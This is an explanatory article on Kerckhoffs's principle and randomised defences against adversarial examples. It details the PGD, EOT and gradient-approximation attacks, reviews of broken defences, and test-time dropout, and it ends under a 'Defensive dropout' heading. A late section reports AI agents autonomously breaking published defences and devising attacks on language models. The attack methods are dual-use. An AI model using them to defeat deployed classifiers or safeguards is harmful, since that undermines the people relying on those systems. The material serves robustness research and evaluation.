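# Kerckhoffs's principle and randomised defences against adversarial examples

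## Public designs, secret keys and random draws

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule from cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It dates from 1883 and concerned military ciphers. Machine learning researchers now apply it to image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can often make a classifier fail by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Some defences try to prevent this by adding randomness while the classifier is in use. A simple example is dropout at test time, which switches off a random selection of the classifier's internal units for each picture.

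Suppose an attacker knows the code, the trained weights and the dropout rate, but not which units the classifier will drop for the next picture. Whether dropout still protects the classifier depends largely on what kind of secret that selection is, and cryptographers have long had to distinguish between kinds of secret.

### Why the design counts as public

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set six conditions for a cipher that an army could use for an unlimited time. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping secret the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices that officers need to apply the cipher, not the key. His third condition was that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

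Kerckhoffs's main practical concern was that if too many people hold a system that needs secrecy, any battle in which one of them takes part may compromise it. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An army cannot easily replace its cipher system in the middle of a war, but two officers can agree on a new key in a moment. Kerckhoffs therefore rejected the code dictionary that the French army was using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He still thought the cipher itself had to be strong, because an army could not count on changing keys in time during a long campaign, and an enemy who solved one dispatch could immediately read every other dispatch written with the same key.

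Claude Shannon turned the rule into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_m$, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. Enciphering the message $M$ with key $i$ gives the cryptogram $E = T_i M$. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key $i$ was chosen.

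Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often know much less than his theory assumes. First, he replied, a codebreaker who is unsure which type of cipher is in use can treat the type as part of the key, so the theory already covers that case. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a defender must expect the enemy to discover any system eventually. Shannon compared this with game theory's assumption that the opponent finds out one's strategy. If a player chooses moves at random, the opponent is then assumed to know the probability of each move but not which one the player will draw.

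A second reason for open designs is that public scrutiny finds flaws. Security specialists have believed this for decades, mostly from experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give the first game-theoretic model of it. Their simplest version has two bug hunters and two systems, which differ only in that the open one costs nothing to examine and the closed one costs $k$. Each hunter is either well-meaning and reports flaws so that the owner can repair them, or malicious and exploits or sells them. Skill has the same distribution in both groups. A find is worth more to a malicious hunter ($V_B$) than to a well-meaning one ($V_G$), because extortion and selling flaws tend to pay more than reporting them.

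A hunter will choose the closed system only if the better chance of being first there makes up for the cost:

$$V \cdot (P_{\text{closed}} - P_{\text{open}}) \geq k$$

Here $P$ is the hunter's probability of being the first to find the flaw. A malicious hunter needs an advantage of only $k/V_B$ to choose the closed system, while a well-meaning one needs the larger $k/V_G$. At skill levels where the advantage falls between those two values, malicious hunters choose the closed system and well-meaning ones stay with the open one. Park and Park use this to prove that, as long as $V_B$ is at least $2k$, the first finder is more likely to be malicious in a closed system than in an open one.

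That result is conditional on someone finding the flaw, and a closed system might escape because nobody looks. Park and Park remove this condition in a larger model with many hunters and varying rewards. With enough hunters, nearly every system attracts some of them, and malicious hunters are more often the first to find the flaw in closed systems, even counting systems where nobody finds it. The proof also requires very large rewards to be more common among malicious hunters than among well-meaning ones. The number of hunters needed can be small. When one hunter in five is malicious, the conservative upper bounds on that number range from 6 to about 60 in most of the settings they computed. The bound rises to 4,303 when the two groups have nearly the same motives, the closed system is hard to examine and skill varies widely.

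The proof for very large numbers of hunters assumes that open systems are free to examine. It might fail if every hunter had to pay even a little to examine them, although Park and Park expect the result to hold at realistic numbers. They also model only the race to find a flaw and assume that a reported flaw gets fixed. This assumption suits a programming error better than a weakness in a trained classifier, which the owner may not know how to repair. For classifiers, then, the stronger reason is probably the first, that code and weights leak and a company that has built its product around them cannot replace them quickly.

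### What a key buys, and what a nonce is for

Shannon measured the size of a key by the logarithm of the number of possible keys. If the size is measured in bits, each added bit doubles the number of keys and the work of trying them all. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all, while the defender needs only sixteen bytes to store the key.

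The Caesar cipher is at the other extreme. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. A codebreaker can try them all and pick the result that makes sense, because a wrong key yields nonsense. In a good modern cipher with a long key, the same property helps the defender. A key with one wrong bit yields nonsense as complete as a key with sixty wrong bits, so the codebreaker cannot tell when a guess is close.

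A large number of keys gives little security if a partly correct key makes part of the text readable. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, in any order, has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet Kerckhoffs showed his readers how to solve one by hand. The most common character in a French message probably stands for E, a three-letter word that begins and ends with E must be *été*, and each letter found helps with the next, so the codebreaker never has to try every key.

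Many ciphers take a nonce as well as a key. A nonce is a value that the sender uses for only one message under a given key. Without one, the same message would always produce the same cryptogram, and an eavesdropper could see when a sender repeated it. The ciphers in the Ascon family, on which the US standards institute NIST (2025) based its new standard for small devices, take a 128-bit nonce along with the secret key. The receiver needs the nonce to decipher the message, so the sender normally transmits it openly. Crypto++ Wiki's *Initialization Vector*, part of the documentation of a widely used programming library, describes such starting values as usually public, and a nonce as one guaranteed to be unique. A nonce need not be secret or random, and a simple counter will often do.

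Cryptographers describe randomised encryption in two ways, and the difference will matter for classifiers. Rogaway's *Nonce-Based Symmetric Encryption* explains that encryption is usually treated as a process that flips its own coins while it runs. The paper instead treats it as a deterministic function, with the starting value as an explicit input that the user supplies. Once the coin flips are an input, one can ask who knows them and when. In a cipher, the answer hardly matters after the message has been sent, because the key is still secret.

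### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

A classifier is meant to give correct answers, even on pictures that someone has tampered with, rather than to hide a message as a cipher does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example as an altered version $x'$ of an ordinary picture $x$ that meets two conditions. The change must be small, $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$, and the classifier must get $x'$ wrong. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. For images, a common choice is to limit the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8.

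Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack. If a classifier names 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and 500 after an attacker has altered them within the budget, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack can lower it. If the inventors of a defence report 99% robust accuracy and a later attack lowers this to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want everyone to quote 80% from then on.

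What one would like to know is the worst case: the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct one. For a realistic network, finding the exact maximum is usually out of reach, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The standard one for limits on each pixel is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in this setting in 2017. It repeats the step

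$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. Then the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or out of the valid range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a value can travel from the original picture to the edge of the budget in four steps, and the later steps let it turn round if the gradient changes sign.

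An attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient directly. If the classifier uses dropout, the attacker also needs a particular selection of units to compute it for.

### What the attacker knows

The defended classifier is a function $f(x; \theta, k, r)$ of the picture $x$ and three other inputs, which differ in how long they last and in who can expect to keep them hidden.

The design $\theta$ is everything the defender could publish: the architecture, the code, the trained weights and the distribution of the random values. For dropout, this includes the rate, say 50%, and the rule that each unit drops out independently. The secret key $k$ is a value that the defender chooses once, keeps from the attacker and reuses for many pictures. Ordinary dropout has no such key. The random draw $r$ is a value that the defence samples afresh for each picture. In dropout, it is the mask, a list of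 zeros and ones that marks each unit as off or on.

A mask of zeros and ones is a secret key if the defender picks it when installing the classifier and uses it for every picture, and a random draw if the defender picks a new one each time. Some researchers have built classifiers around lasting secrets like the first. Computers usually generate random-looking masks from a starting number called a seed. An attacker who learns the seed and the generator can work out every mask in advance, so the defender needs to protect the seed as carefully as a key.

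| Setting | What the attacker knows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | How the defence works in general, and usually the classifier's answers to queries | Trained weights, any key, the mask |
| White-box attack | The full design, with weights and dropout rate | Any key, the mask for the next picture |
| White-box attack with a leaked key | The full design and the key | The mask for the next picture |
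| Fixed-draw test | The full design, any key and the mask | Nothing |

In the fixed-draw test, the attacker and defender use the same known mask, so the classifier is no longer random. The opening question is about the white-box attack on a classifier without a key, where the attacker knows everything except the mask.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers almost unchanged. A defender may not assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the weights. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since surviving such an attack is a bare minimum and gives no evidence that the defence will survive the next attack. The defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, but must justify doing so. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not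 be able to extract it by querying the system.

Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the classifier's output. An attacker who has the weights can compute the output without the vector, subtract it from the observed output, and recover the secret after a single query. They accept random values chosen fresh for each input, provided the attacker knows the distribution. They also ask defenders to state what they assume the attacker knows about the randomness.

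A dropout mask easily meets these requirements, because the classifier replaces it after every picture and an attacker who extracts an old mask learns nothing about the next. But the requirements suit a long-lived key much better than a random draw that is used once. They establish that a defender may fairly keep the mask secret, but not how much protection the secrecy gives.

The mask resembles both a nonce and a key. Like a nonce, it is fresh for each input. But a sender can reveal a nonce only because a key remains secret, and this defence has no key. Shannon called a cipher without a key a degenerate system, with a single transformation and no secrecy. The mask is still like a key in one respect, because the attacker has to submit the picture before the classifier draws the mask and so can't know the mask when choosing the picture. Its nearest relative may be the key of the Vernam cipher,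 which is random, secret and never repeated.

A layer of 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ possible dropout masks, vastly more than the number of keys in any cipher in common use. Carlini and colleagues warn against inferring security from such numbers, because an attacker can often find a change that works across a moderate number of random choices and keeps working for new ones. Masks also differ from keys, however many there are. A wrong key turns a message into nonsense, whereas a classifier with dropout must give the right answer on an ordinary picture under nearly every mask, or its clean accuracy collapses. This leaves open whether a picture prepared against a few masks would also fool the classifier under the others.

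## How defences are tested against attackers who know them

An attacker who can't know which dropout mask a classifier will draw can still work out how it behaves on average over many masks, which is often enough to fool it. In 2018 and 2020, researchers collected defences accepted at leading machine learning conferences and attacked each one with full knowledge of its design. Most were much weaker than their inventors had reported. Many of the inventors had also tested against an attacker who knew the design, but took the failure of their own attack as a sign of security.

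### Gradient masking

PGD moves each pixel value in the direction that the gradient indicates. If the gradient is zero, wrong or different every time, PGD fails to find the adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced it to three features of defences. Some defences contain an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Some are random, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the others. Some run a network many times in succession, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

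Athalye and colleagues also listed checks whose failure suggests that a defence masks its gradients. Attacks that take many steps should do better than single-step attacks, and attacks that use the weights should do better than those that don't. Allowing larger changes to a picture should help the attacker, and with no limit on the changes the attack should succeed on every picture. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, something is wrong with the gradients. A defence can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients.

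A defence called thermometer encoding showed one of the signs. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the code changes in jumps, PGD has no slope to follow. The inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, at a budget of about 8/255. But adversarial examples made against a different classifier lowered the accuracy to 67%. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and use those same pictures, so the true figure could not have been 80%. A better white-box attack reduced the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47% in the same review.

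### Averaging over draws and approximating the gradient

The standard remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker samples $n$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from the published distribution, computes the gradient for each, and takes the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x;\theta,r),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(x;\theta,r_i),y)$$

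PGD then takes its step along this average. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 under half the dropout masks and lowers it by 1 under the other half. An attacker who looks at one mask will move the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average over all masks is +1, so an attacker who samples enough of them will nearly always brighten the pixel. The resulting picture is tailored to the average over masks rather than to any single one, so the attacker doesn't need to know which mask the classifier will draw.

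The precision of the attacker's average gradient depends on how much the gradients vary between masks and how many masks the attacker samples. The number of possible masks hardly matters, just as the size of the population hardly affects the precision of an opinion poll. An attacker may need no more samples for a layer with $2^{1000}$ possible masks than for one with a thousand. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, a defence related to dropout.

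EOT computes one gradient for each random draw at every attack step, so with ten draws, an attack of 100 steps needs 1,000 gradients per picture, and one of 10,000 steps needs 100,000. Randomness therefore slows the attack by a constant factor, whereas each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key. Athalye and colleagues did not count such a delay as protection, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Attackers can sometimes avoid the extra gradients by taking many small steps with one draw each, which also averages out the randomness.

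For operations without a usable slope, Athalye and colleagues introduced a technique with the long name backward pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass turns the picture into an answer, and the backward pass works out how each pixel value affected it. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute in place of the awkward operation on the backward pass. Many defences first clean the picture with some function $g$ that changes it only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest substitute is then to pretend that $g$ changes nothing:

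$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, since both round to 96, and the true gradient is zero. The attacker instead uses a substitute gradient, calculated as if the rounded value rose along with the original. The attack keeps raising the value, and once it passes 112 the rounded value jumps to 128.

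Each step is only roughly right, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute on both passes works much less well: it failed completely against one of the defences in the review and was many times less effective against another. Used on the backward pass alone, it defeated PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. PixelDefend's inventors had reported 46% robust accuracy and thought it too difficult to compute gradients through the whole cleaning process. Athalye and colleagues used the approximation to lower that accuracy to 9%. If a defence is random and also has no usable gradient, the attacker can combine the two techniques.

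### The reviews of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose inventors had claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. The attackers knew the distribution of any random values a defence used but not the values drawn, and they kept their changes to each picture within the limit that the defence's inventors had chosen. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%, including stochastic activation pruning and a defence that randomly resized the picture, both at 0%. The seventh, a cleaning method tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the figures their inventors had reported.

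The review changed how researchers tested their defences. In 2017 almost none had tried an adaptive attack, which is one built for the particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether this had made the results reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They circumvented all of them, though almost all the researchers who proposed these defences had tried adaptive attacks.

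Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, and looked for a loss that PGD could raise steadily and that accurately measured whether the attack was succeeding. Their attacks were usually simpler than those the defence's inventors had tried. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what needed to change. All but one of the inventor teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

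One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture switches many units at once and the loss changes abruptly. Its inventors had reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The defence isn't random, but averaging gradients worked against it too. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 copies of the picture with random noise added, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. Another defence used so few random samples that it misclassified an unaltered picture 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could have submitted the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

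In their review, Tramèr and colleagues objected to the evidence that inventors had offered for their defences. They did not try to reduce every defence's accuracy under attack to zero, and they allowed that some of the underlying ideas might still have merit.

### A detector that looked secure

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that uses random noise to recognise adversarial examples, and tested it with EOT. The detector was among the thirteen defences in the 2020 review.

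A classifier gives every class a score, and its answer is the class with the highest one. If it assigns the picture $x$ to class $y$, then $\ell_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$ is the lead of that class over another class $i$, where $z$ stands for the scores. The detector adds random noise $\delta$ to the picture many times and measures how much of the lead disappears on average:

$$D_i(x) = \ell_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

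The detector rejects the picture if this drop exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. Ordinary pictures should pass, because classifiers normally learn to tolerate a little noise. An adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes, so noise disturbs the pattern and shifts the scores back towards the true class. On CIFAR-10, with a large standard network and a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of the adversarial examples that ordinary PGD produced and wrongly rejected 0.2% of unaltered pictures.

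Roth and colleagues then made a fair attempt at white-box testing, with an attacker who knows about the detector and the distribution of its noise. At every PGD step they averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture, so that the result would still fool the classifier after the detector added its own noise. The detector caught 71.4% of these adversarial examples on the large network, and 75.5% and 81.3% on two smaller ones. They also tried computing gradients through the detector's statistical test, but the averaged attack worked best.

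Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the drop has two parts, the lead without noise and the average lead with noise, and that each earlier attack had got at least one of them wrong. Suppose, for example, that the detector rejects any picture whose drop is above 3.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |
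| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 1 | −4 | 5 | Yes |
| PGD | 30 | 8 | 22 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Scores copied from an ordinary picture, averaged over noise | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just across the border between two classes, where noise easily pushes the picture back. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the classifier far more confident than it is about an ordinary picture. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer more stable, but the confidence remains abnormally high and there is still a large drop.

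The better attack tries to make the classifier's scores look ordinary. The attacker takes an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and uses PGD to minimise $\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the scores of the altered picture $x'$ and those of $x_t$. With this change alone, the detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples. A version of the detector that used more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per picture, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The classifier got all of these pictures wrong, and the budget was still 8/255.

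Roth and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both attacked the detector knowing its design but not the noise it would draw. Roth and colleagues averaged over the noise correctly, but their loss rewarded high confidence, which set off the detector. The detector might do better on top of an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to work less well in that case but did not test it.

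### What a failed attack is worth

Kerckhoffs's principle specifies what the attacker is assumed to know, but not how well the attacker uses that knowledge. In cryptography, many specialists usually attack a new cipher for years and publish partial attacks on weakened versions, which indicate how much margin the full cipher has. A defence for a classifier has often been tested only by its inventors, for as long as it took to write the paper. This limited testing is made worse by an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues pointed out, which is that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, whereas its inventor has to show that there is none.

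Attacks on classifiers also differ from attacks on cryptographic protocols. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that human ingenuity has produced most of the best attacks on protocols, while algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break defences against adversarial examples far better than people could by hand. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless insisted that nobody can automate a good adaptive attack. Both observations can hold because PGD automates the search for an adversarial example, but a person still chooses the objective. In the case of the noise detector, a person first had to see that the attack should copy ordinary scores. When PGD fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, the gradient may be masked, or someone may have chosen the wrong objective. The robust accuracy looks equally good in all three cases, so a failed attack on a classifier is much weaker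 evidence of security than a failed attack on a cipher that many people have studied.

### Today's routine test

Researchers now use a fixed set of attacks so that tests depend less on the inventor's skill. The most common set is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. It is built around a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. This version starts with large steps and halves them at certain checkpoints if too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best picture found so far. The standard mode, for classifiers without randomness, combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The randomised mode uses two attacks, both forms of this PGD with different losses, and usually averages each gradient over 20 random draws. At 100 steps per attack, it computes 4,000 gradients for each picture.

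In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues used this mode in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* to test a classifier built from oscillators. Its units behave like small rotating arrows that pull on their neighbours, and the random draw sets their starting positions. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, a method the researchers call oscillatory predictive learning. It trains on no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 86.81% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 76.63%, averaged over five trained copies. The best earlier randomised defence in their comparison had a robust accuracy of 71.29%.

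They also ran several other attacks on the same classifier:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores | 81.81% |
| PGD with 10 steps, 5 draws per step | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack, randomised mode, 20 draws per step | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps, 5 draws per step | 76.10% |
| Adversarial examples made against an ordinary network | 70.59% |

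It is reassuring that more PGD steps do more damage and that the attack without gradients does less damage than those with them. But the most successful attack never used the classifier's weights. The attacker computed the pictures on a standard network and transferred them to the classifier. The same warning sign exposed thermometer encoding, although the gap was 13 percentage points there and is about 6 here. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the figure from AutoAttack is not a worst case and that a stronger adaptive attack might lower it. Under the rule of quoting the result of the best known attack, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. It would probably be lower still if a picture counted as safe only when it survived every attack in the table.

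It is also unclear how much the random starting positions contribute. In one comparison by Habibi and colleagues, a version with fixed starting positions balanced clean and robust accuracy much better than a random version trained with one part of its objective switched off. Another small change, from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators, raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. The researchers do not yet have a theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

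The randomised mode leaves much untested for any defence. Both of its attacks follow the gradients that the defence supplies, so masked gradients can make both fail. Neither attack has an objective designed for the defence, and such an objective was decisive in the attack on the noise detector. The protocol does not establish whether 20 draws are enough for a particular defence, or how well the classifier would perform if the attacker knew the draw. It also does not cover an attacker who resubmits a picture after a failure. A defence that scores highly in this mode has passed a useful minimum test, but someone still has to study its design and try to break it.

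### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could eventually do some of that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure whether language models can break published defences without human help. They started from about 612,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and tried to run each one. They couldn't get most of them to work, even after hours of effort. The remaining 46 papers provided 51 implementations, and the benchmark adds 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

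For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working way to run the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of all the pictures. An attack usually counts as successful if the classifier's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The agent may also see the paper, but neither this nor a published attack on the defence helped. There is no limit on time or attempts.

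The agent works through the same stages as a human attacker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single step along the gradient produced adversarial examples for 13, and full PGD succeeded against 11, or 21%. The agent kept running into masked gradients and never found the right way round them. It had a more basic problem with some randomised defences, where it reproduced the classifier correctly but rejected its own work because the outputs didn't match exactly from one run to the next.

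Much of the difficulty came from the code rather than the defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. On the simplified course exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time.

In the July 2025 version of the study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. These scores predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate what agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents working on a related task, attacks on language models. They ran their own experiments and devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

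## Dropout at test time

Researchers introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network learns peculiarities of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. For each training picture, the computer switches off each unit in a layer with some probability, often one half, and adjusts the weights of the thinned network that remains. Because any of the other units may be off, each unit has to learn something useful on its own. A layer of $n$ units contains $2^n$ possible thinned networks, which all share one set of weights.

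After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and use every unit. Without a correction, the next layer would then receive larger inputs than it did in training. If each unit stays on with probability $q$, the usual correction is to divide the outputs of the surviving units by $q$ during training, which makes the expected input the same with and without dropout. The full network then gives roughly the average of all the thinned networks' answers in a single run.

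Test-time dropout keeps dropping units at random after training, so the classifier uses a different thinned network each time it receives a picture, and its scores vary from run to run. Some researchers have used this variation to detect adversarial examples, by running the classifier many times on each picture and rejecting those on which the thinned networks disagree. Others have classified each picture with a single thinned network, hoping that the attacker prepared it for a different one.

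### Disagreement as a warning sign

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed the detector. They run the classifier $T = 50$ times with a dropout rate of 0.5 and measure how much the answers vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)$$

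Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the list of class probabilities from the $i$-th thinned network, and $U$ is the variance of these probabilities across the networks, summed over the classes. If there are two classes and every thinned network outputs (0.9, 0.1), then $U$ is 0. If half of them output (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), then $U$ is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The detector rejects a picture when $U$ exceeds a threshold.

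The idea draws on a mathematical result that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, with the spread of answers across thinned networks indicating the model's uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples lie away from the region of ordinary pictures, so the thinned networks' answers should vary more on them.

This was often true. On CIFAR-10, an attack that looks for the smallest possible change raised the uncertainty above that of the original picture in 92.9% of cases, and a single step along the gradient did so in 74.7%. Feinman and colleagues also tried an attack much like PGD. It raised the uncertainty in 83.4% of cases when it stopped as soon as the classifier got the picture wrong, but in only 4.0% when it continued well past that point. With enough steps, the attack made the thinned networks agree on the wrong label more closely than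 they had agreed on the right one, although nobody had designed it to evade the detector.

Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares the activity in the network's last hidden layer with that of training pictures from the predicted class. Together, the two measures separated adversarial examples from ordinary and noisy pictures with a score of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless picture, so guessing would give 50%. These figures don't show how well dropout works alone, and they cover only attacks that don't try to evade the detector.

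### Making the thinned networks agree

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors, and they tested the dropout measure separately from the other one. Their standard attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

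where $Z$ stands for the classifier's scores. The first term is the squared distance between the altered picture and the original. The second falls as class $t$ gains on its nearest rival, until it leads by $\kappa$. The attack finds the constant $c$ by trial.

When Carlini and Wagner ran this attack without trying to evade the detector, the detector caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then tried to evade it by treating "adversarial" as one more class, whose score rises with $U$, and designing the attack to avoid that class too. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

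The trouble was numerical. The measure $U$ is built from probabilities, which can range over several orders of magnitude, and the rest of the attack works with raw scores, so no value of $c$ balanced the two. Carlini and Wagner dropped $U$ from the attack altogether. They sampled $K$ masks, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ without randomness, and averaged the loss over all of them:

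$$\ell'(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If enough thinned networks classify an image as $t$, nearly all the others should too, which leaves no disagreement to detect. The attack resembles EOT, but it samples the masks once instead of drawing new ones at every step. It succeeded 98% of the time, and images prepared against a limited number of masks fooled the classifier under masks the attacker had never seen.

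The attack did have to change the pictures more. On MNIST, the average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.68, a change people might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the changes remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.1 equals changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5/255, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255.

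None of the other nine detectors did so well. Carlini and Wagner called dropout by far the most effective technique they had examined and the only one they had not completely broken. Another detector, the second measure used by Feinman and colleagues, required a slightly larger change on MNIST (3.81) but was useless on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner explained the extra distance by comparing the attack with one on a classifier whose weights are secret. An attacker without the weights has to train a similar network and hope that adversarial examples transfer, which on CIFAR-10 takes changes about four times as large as usual. An attacker who has the weights but not the mask faces much the same problem, because the picture has to fool a network the attacker has never seen. Keeping the mask secret therefore protected the classifier almost as well as keeping the weights secret, but secret weights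 don't give much protection. When Carlini and Wagner prepared pictures on one MNIST network with dropout and tried them on another, trained on different data, 90% of them worked, and 98% did with 15% more distortion.

### Defensive dropout
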